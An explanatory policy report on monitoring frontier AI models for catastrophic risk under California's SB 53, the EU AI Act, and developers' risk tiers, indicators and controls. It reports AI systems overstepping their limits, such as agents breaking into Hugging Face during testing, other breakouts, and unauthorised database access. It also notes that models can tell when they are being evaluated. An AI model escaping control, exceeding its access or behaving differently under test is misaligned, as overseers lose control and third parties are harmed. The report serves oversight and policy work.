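# Monitoring frontier AI for catastrophic risk: indicators, thresholds and records

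## Catastrophic risk, risk tiers and monitoring: what the terms mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers and several governments take seriously the possibility that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems without human direction, or escape the control of the people who run it. Monitoring for catastrophic risk means repeatedly measuring how close a model is to being able to do these things, how it behaves in use, and whether its safeguards work. It also means deciding in advance what the developer must do in response to a given measurement.

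Developers began this voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out levels of danger, the tests for them and the safeguards each level requires. California and the EU have since passed laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet them. California's law covers "catastrophic risk" and the EU's covers "systemic risk", terms that overlap a good deal, though some harms fall under only one of them.

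### Catastrophic risk in California

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size in a single incident. The line lies at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at property damaged or lost to a value of over one billion dollars. It makes no difference whether the developer is training the model, storing it, using it in-house or selling access to it. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

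- helping someone, as an expert could, to make or release a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

On its plain wording, the second route covers a cyberattack that a model runs by itself but not one that a criminal directs step by step, because the criminal is supervising the model. This is true however much damage the attack does.

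The statute excludes some risks even when they meet all these conditions. A developer need not count information that a model outputs if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a public source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion covers, for example, the contents of a chemistry textbook on the open web. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

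SB 53 sets a minimum size for the harm but does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another is certain to cause an incident that kills 45 and injures nobody. Only the first can be a catastrophic risk under the statute, even though its expected deaths are 0.6 and the second's are 45. Whether the first qualifies depends on whether a 1 per cent chance is material, which the developer has to judge for itself.

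The figure of 50 is a legislative choice, and it changed while the bill was under debate. In an earlier California Assembly analysis, the threshold was more than 100 deaths or one billion dollars in damage. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from 100 million to 500 million dollars and removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

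Coverage depends first on computing power. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That total must include the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A base model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model once its developer uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than 500 million dollars in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must write a framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up with a 3 × 10²⁶ model and 300 million dollars in revenue doesn't need a framework, but it must publish a basic transparency report and notify the state of critical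 safety incidents, which are defined separately.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a small group gets expert-level instructions for a nerve agent from a frontier model, could not have found them elsewhere, and kills 40 people on a train. The case clearly fits the definition's weapon route, but the deaths alone fall 11 short of the 51 that the definition requires. The definition is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 11 serious injuries would make up the difference. A nerve agent that kills 40 people will very probably injure more than 11 others.

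Suppose a developer learns that its model helped kill 40 people, and nobody else was badly hurt. The event falls below SB 53's threshold, but the risk may not, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could foreseeably occur. The developer therefore has to consider how many people the same help could foreseeably kill next time. If the answer is 60, there is a catastrophic risk even though no catastrophe has occurred.

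Now suppose that AI agents built on a frontier model defraud 60,000 people of 20,000 dollars each, which comes to 1.2 billion dollars. Theft by false pretense is on the statute's list, and "property" includes intangible property, so there is a good argument that money in a bank account counts. The trouble is the phrase "single incident", which the statute leaves undefined. If each fraud is an incident, the largest loss is 20,000 dollars and the definition is nowhere near satisfied. If one group of agents ran the whole campaign from one deployment, a court could reasonably call it one incident with 60,000 victims. If hundreds of unconnected swindlers each used the model in their own way, that argument looks weak to me-

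 the losses share a tool and nothing more, and because the swindlers direct the model themselves, the requirement that it act without human oversight fails too.

Real events raise the same difficulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control". He counted 80 incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evading control is one of the statute's routes to catastrophic risk, but it is not enough by itself. Someone still has to show that such an escape could foreseeably do harm on the scale the statute sets.

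### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the Act's definitions, systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

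That makes the EU term relative, whereas California's threshold of 50 people is fixed. As the best models improve, the level that counts as high-impact rises too, and a danger that was systemic can stop being so once ordinary models also pose it.

For the companies that sign the Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes the idea more concrete. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

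- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

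Signatories must also look for other systemic risks from their own models, ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power. None of California's routes covers harmful manipulation. The cyber entry is also broader than California's because it includes models that make human attackers more effective.

The EU definition classifies both invented cases differently. The nerve-agent attack belongs under the first heading whether it kills 40 people or 400. The frauds could count as harmful manipulation, and nobody has to decide whether they make up one incident, because the definition covers harm that accumulates across a population. But if older and weaker models could run the same frauds equally well, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and may not be systemic.

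Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to be covered. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the article has no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, and must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The chairs of the safety chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

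The Code binds only the providers that sign it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Providers that don't sign must still meet their duties under the AI Act and show by other means that they do.

### Risk tiers

No test can measure how many deaths a model would cause, so developers measure a proxy, usually what the model can do, and divide it into risk tiers. Each tier is a defined level of danger with specific safeguards.

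OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two risk tiers in each of three fields. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing way of doing severe harm. Critical means that it creates a new way of doing such harm, with no ready precedent. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 200 people would easily meet the definition in California's SB 53 but fall well below OpenAI's threshold, although the company says its wider safety work also addresses lesser harms.

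Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2) and has another threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind calls its tiers critical capability levels.

| Framework | Tier | What places a model there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
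| | Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle with no human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| | Critical | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
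| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
| | Critical | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people make known chemical or biological weapons |
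| | CB-2 | Significantly helps people make novel chemical or biological weapons |
| | AI research threshold | Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Has a capability that, without safeguards, may bring a heightened risk of severe harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Set by each signatory | For each of the four named risks, at least one measurable tier must lie above the model |

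Models have already reached some of these tiers. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary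 user account.

These results are impressive, though they come from the company that built the model. One half of the Critical test refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert sessions that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. The framework sets no number for "many", so people based the designation on their judgement of several kinds of evidence, and a stricter reader could have required more.

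A second designation followed within eight weeks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had released Terra, also at Critical, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and through its API at one dollar per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company had meanwhile held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. So a tier describes what a model can do, and the model's public release also depends on its safeguards and behaviour.

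Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, at CB-1 but not at CB-2.

For a named risk such as cyber offence, the EU Code requires a signatory to define tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the signatory therefore has to add another. OpenAI is a signatory, and the top tier in its April 2025 framework is Critical. To satisfy the Code for Astra and Terra, it needs a cyber tier above Critical, either in a revised framework or in the version it gives to the EU's AI Office. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, but Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 text in late October.

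The companies' tiers also lack a common scale, and they seem unlikely to get one soon. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern known biological weapons, but each company wrote its own definition and runs its own tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

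### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and incident report

The ExploitBench run was an evaluation, which is a test of one model under set conditions at one moment. Monitoring is repeated observation tied to a decision. An evaluation can become part of monitoring if the developer repeats it on a schedule and has decided how to respond to a given result.

Repeating a test helps a developer estimate how soon a model will reach a threshold, which a single result cannot do. Suppose a developer has promised to act when a model under development solves 30 per cent of a set of hard attack tasks, and the last three monthly results were 6, 9 and 13.5 per cent. The rate is growing by half each month, so the latest result is less reassuring than it would be alone. If that growth continues, the rate will be about 20 per cent next month and just over 30 the month after, which gives the developer two months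 to prepare.

The European Commission's Code of Practice includes both halves of the definition. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may set by time, training compute or stage of development. After release, they carry out post-market monitoring until they retire the model from the market, and can draw on user feedback, bug bounties, logs or searches of public forums. The Code ties this work to decisions about whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the signatory must update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the signatory judges the risk acceptable.

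Engineers also use "monitoring" in a narrower sense, for software that watches a model at work and can stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a system for Astra as an additional layer of protection. Such a system is a safeguard, but it also serves as monitoring in the wider sense when somebody counts its alarms over time and the count can change a decision.

An audit examines the company, checking whether it ran the tests it promised, whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the safeguards on paper exist in practice. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Here too, the laboratories use the term in a second sense. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes OpenAI's "adversarial auditing", in which AI agents search for violations in another model's behaviour.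 This is a kind of evaluation that can find failures fixed tests miss, but its findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and it does not estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

In an incident report, a developer describes an event to an authority. In California, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Each report is a single observation, made after something has gone wrong. Under the Code, signatories must use information about serious incidents in their risk assessments, and a serious incident or near miss can oblige them to reassess the framework itself.

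## Why monitoring is required as well as testing before release

A developer that tests a model carefully before release learns a good deal about its dangers. The argument that the law should also require the developer to monitor the model rests on five claims:

1. The model's risk changes after the test.
2. The developer holds most of the relevant information.
3. The evidence that would explain an incident is scattered, and it soon disappears unless somebody recorded it beforehand.
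4. Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps.
5. The information is worth what it costs.

A careful developer might agree that risk changes and that records matter, and monitor its models even if no law requires it. The argument for a legal duty therefore depends heavily on the gaps in voluntary disclosure and whether filling them is worth the money.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

In California, this argument began in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess their models and put safeguards in place before release. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom still favoured acting early, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He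 had asked three academics to lead a working group on what the state should do, and the group gave its answer in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

They start from the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave it no time to prepare.

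As a solution, they propose laws that produce evidence, for instance by making developers publish their safety practices, protecting outside researchers and setting up a system for reporting harm. They describe this as "trust but verify", meaning that the government relies on what developers know about their own technology, and somebody independent checks their claims.

If a government acts too early and the models turn out to be safe, requiring reports does less harm than a ban, because it wastes some staff time but doesn't forfeit whatever good the models would have done. The government still has to decide when to act, since evidence takes time to collect and it must judge how much is enough.

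In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was building the approach into SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer offer guidance on carrying it out. *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the claims. The group calls the law a "critical first step" and wants California to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

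The Carnegie report is not independent support for the California one. Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. But the Carnegie report can draw on events since the California report, in which models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These events weaken the case for waiting to act on cyberattacks, but they provide much less evidence about biological weapons.

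### How risk changes after the test

A model can become more dangerous without being changed. Bommasani and colleagues point to inference scaling, which means using more computing power when the model runs. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard attack task in 2 per cent of attempts, and a user can tell when it has succeeded. With 10 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 100 attempts it is about 87 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts are rarely fully independent. Even so, a developer that reports only the single-attempt success rate would badly understate what a user can do by trying repeatedly.

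Giving a model new tools also changes the risks it poses, for example when a model that could only write text can now operate a browser. Further training can change them too. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that revised versions might reach the critical level within the next few months.

Testing before release can miss failures that are rare per conversation but numerous in wide use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no dangerous failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). If the released model then has 10 million similar conversations a day, there could be up to 3,000 failures daily, which only observation of the model in use could reveal. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can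 often detect when somebody is evaluating them, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

Better testing before release would help, but it can't replace monitoring. A developer could allow 100 attempts, connect the tools that users will have, and repeat the test after every change. SB 53 already requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. But regular retesting is itself a form of monitoring, and better tests don't solve the problem of rare failures, because no developer can simulate 10 million conversations a day.

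Monitoring is required as well as testing before release, but it also has to cover training and evaluation, because testing a model can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.

### What the developer knows and what it doesn't

Outsiders see little of how developers work. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for measures to reduce those risks and 15 per cent for the models' effects in the world.

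Bommasani and colleagues also cite two historical examples. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while they campaigned to cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but the examples show why a government might not want to depend on a company's goodwill when only the company has the data.

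A low transparency score doesn't prove that the developer knows more than it publishes. It may know very little about what happens to its model in hospitals or banks, or on the computers of people who downloaded it. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology and its harms, and therefore want thousands of outside researchers to be free to look for problems.

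Nobody else has access comparable to a developer's when it comes to training, internal tests and the company's own safeguards. But a monitoring system that relied only on reports from developers would miss many of AI's effects in the world. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by also letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Records must exist before the incident

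Recital (j) of the EU Code's safety chapter explains why developers should keep records before anything goes wrong. By the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information is often scattered, and some may be lost.

Suppose a customer uses a model as an agent, and the agent breaks into another company. The developer has the customer's instructions, the customer has a log of the commands the agent ran, and the victim has a list of logins. The customer deletes its log after 7 days, but the victim only notices the intrusion after 20. An investigator can find out what the customer asked for and which accounts the agent logged in to, but not which commands it ran in between.

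Records of uneventful use matter too, because an agent's search for passwords before an attack means little unless investigators know how often it searches for passwords when nothing goes wrong.

SB 53 deals with monitoring only indirectly. The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies such incidents, and if it commits to detailed logging there, the state can enforce that commitment. If the framework is vague, a developer with poor records may never discover an incident, so the deadline would never start.

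Privacy is a serious objection. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the transparency they recommend reveals no personal information, but they make an exception for detailed usage data, which includes much of what a developer would need to log. Developers can restrict access, delete records early and give the government only summaries. However, early deletion brings back the original problem, because seven days was too short in the invented case.

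Openly released models raise a second difficulty, because the developer cannot log what happens on someone else's computer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that websites hosting such models could count downloads or queries. This would show how widely people use a model, but not what they do with it. Records are still needed despite both difficulties, but a law can reasonably require them mainly for models that developers run on their own systems.

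### Why not leave disclosure to the companies?

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. But it found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. It also found that the government needs timely incident reports to respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

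A legislature's findings are not evidence by themselves, but assessments of frontier companies' risk management support them. According to a summary of these assessments by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. Fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

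People who prefer voluntary commitments can point to companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach even though it fell outside California's disclosure rules, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies can also change a voluntary practice faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This view has political support. In late September, leading AI executives met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

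The companies deserve credit for their disclosures, but these don't prove that voluntary disclosure is complete. If ten companies had suffered breakouts and seven had kept quiet, the public would have seen the same three announcements. Competition also gives each company a reason to hold back. The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reports that a Google DeepMind employee doubted that companies behind the leaders could risk easing off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The case against this claim is the weakest of the five, and OpenAI now accepts the claim too.

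### How OpenAI's position changed

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

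The definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but leaves out many other cases. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research or one that gave a tester a workable plan for a biological weapon, because neither would have bypassed a third party's controls.

Journalists disagree about how much of a reversal this was. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", but the bill OpenAI fought that year was SB 1047. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company lobbied against SB 53 itself in 2025. The Next Web reported only that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

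On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He did not ask for a veto or mention SB 53 by number, but his proposal would have left California with little to enforce against a company that had signed either agreement. Transformer interpreted the letter as a request for a free pass in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The letter is better described as seeking a way around state requirements than as opposing SB 53, although it doesn't rule out other lobbying.

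OpenAI's position was still changing in 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois and warned states against "policy creep". He listed frameworks, incident reports and audits as the essential elements, but not monitoring during training, which OpenAI requested five weeks later, in August. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Lehane went beyond the August request. He argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that developers "should be required to monitor" for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that violates human intent or set boundaries. He also wanted developers to notify affected organisations promptly in writing when a model broke into their systems.

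California's legislative session ended ten days after the August request. Lehane endorsed four bills that had passed, but as he describes them, none requires monitoring during training.

Anthropic's position changed less. It backed SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill was signed, but said it would have preferred federal rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Several trade groups opposed the bill or demanded amendments.

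Critics suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said smaller competitors might struggle with costs that OpenAI can absorb. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Calvin seems right to judge the request separately from OpenAI's motives. A rule that suits OpenAI may still be a good rule, and the case for monitoring during training rests on the breach.

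### Fifty states, fifty rules?

Lehane's July article also makes the usual argument against leaving the matter to states, which is that differing laws confuse consumers, are hard for regulators to enforce and divert developers' resources from safety work. States also lack access to the classified information that some national security tests require. OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt as a national standard.

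The worry about cost is reasonable. Sending the same record to three states costs a developer little, but if each state defines an incident differently, the developer needs three sets of rules for deciding what to record. California's SB 53 prevents this within the state by overriding new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it can't bind other states.

This argument is about which government should impose the duty, so it doesn't count against any of the five claims. It would be a reason to wait for Congress only if Congress were about to act, and in August The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked. Until that changes, matching state laws look like the better choice.

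### Is the information worth its cost?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure costs companies little because they already produce much of the information for their own use. That is plausible for test results and written procedures, but less so for continuous monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed "meaningful compute". The statement gives no figure and covers more safeguards than monitoring, but it suggests that the cost of monitoring may not be trivial.

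Suppose monitoring costs a developer 20 million dollars a year. If its only benefit were to prevent a one-billion-dollar incident, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that incident by two percentage points. For a ten-billion-dollar incident, 0.2 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can yet estimate the actual reduction with any confidence. Monitoring would provide some of the data needed to estimate it, which is a reason to start with the cheaper kinds and expand them if they prove useful.

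Limiting the duty to large developers spares start-ups the cost, but models below the computing threshold also carry some risk, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The legislature conceded in its findings that such models may need further legislation.

The benefit also depends on somebody using the information. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues reply that journalists, researchers and civil society can hold companies to account once the information is public. But the most sensitive material under SB 53 isn't public. Developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. For that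 material, accountability depends on officials having the time and skill to read it. The EU Code has a similar weakness. CSET notes that signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only in limited circumstances.

The verification in SB 53's "trust but verify" approach was weak from the start. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the maximum civil penalty had been cut from $10 million to $1 million. The lower figure is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue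 for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Whistleblowers were meant to fill part of the gap, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are excluded. An engineer who maintains training servers and discovers a breakout may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect a report of illegal conduct. If employees speak up because they wrongly believe they are protected, they are worse off than if the new protections did not exist. California has since adopted standards for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), which should help with checking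 documents.

Others think that even honest, verified disclosure is too weak, and want the law to forbid dangerous development or release, as SB 1047 would have done. ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". These critics have a point, since a developer that sets itself lax thresholds can comply fully with SB 53 while taking large risks. But binding limits would increase the need for monitoring, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on a capability that nobody measures.

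Monitoring is therefore worthwhile when the company already has the information, or when it could stop a break-in during training. In other cases, its value depends on whether an official or auditor reads the results and has the power to act on them.

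## From a risk scenario to an indicator and a limit

A developer that monitors its models has to choose what to measure and decide which results should change its plans. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a method for doing both, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer starts from the amount of risk it will accept and works back to test scores and safeguards:

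1. It sets a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that it commits not to exceed.
2. It models the ways in which an AI system could lead to harm, step by step, and estimates how likely each step is.
3. It chooses key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurable signals of the size of a risk, and key control indicators (KCIs), which are measurable signals of how well a safeguard works.
4. It pairs their thresholds, so that when a KRI reaches one value, a KCI must reach another.

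Campos and colleagues want the developer to do most of this before the final training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

### Setting a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance combines the size of a harm with its probability over a set period. Campos and colleagues prefer numbers for both, such as less than an X per cent chance of Y million dollars in economic damage per year. When the size is hard to quantify, they accept a description of the harm with a numerical probability. One of their examples is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would allow roughly one such attack every ten years. Many people would consider that far too many, and they can object because the tolerance is stated as a number.

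California's SB 53 specifies a size of harm but no probability, so it does not set a full risk tolerance. Almost no developer had set one by 2025. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances through a democratic process, and that developers should set and publish their own until regulators do.

### Modelling a scenario

A risk model describes a sequence of events through which an AI system's capability could lead to harm, with an estimate for each event. Engineers in other industries build such models in two directions. In a fault tree they start from the accident and work back to its possible causes, and in an event tree they start from one failure and follow what could happen next.

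*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from deliberate misuse by multiplying four numbers: how many people try a given attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. It then splits the probability of success into steps. Suppose a ransomware gang gets into a network in 20 per cent of its attempts, spreads through the network in half of those cases, and encrypts the files in 90 per cent of the cases where it spreads, for an overall success rate of 9 per cent. An AI model that doubles the gang's chance of breaking in also doubles the overall rate, to 18 per cent, whereas one that makes the encryption certain to work raises it only to 10 per cent. The developer should therefore test its model on breaking in.

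To connect a test score with these numbers, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model is to succeed at this step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives them a rough curve from test score to risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Because each expert had to make 50 estimates for that attack alone, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late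 2025 increased the expected damage.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average. Because this second cause is a flaw in the estimation, the apparent reduction deserves little weight.

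### Pairing indicators with controls

The most important key risk indicator (KRI) is usually the model's capability, for instance the share of tasks it solves in a hacking test. A developer can also track signals from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models.

Campos and colleagues group KCIs by type of safeguard. A containment KCI measures how hard it is to steal the model and, for a model that acts autonomously, how hard it is for it to escape. A deployment KCI could be the number of conversations per month in which users bypass the safeguards. An assurance KCI would measure positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to produce such evidence with high confidence.

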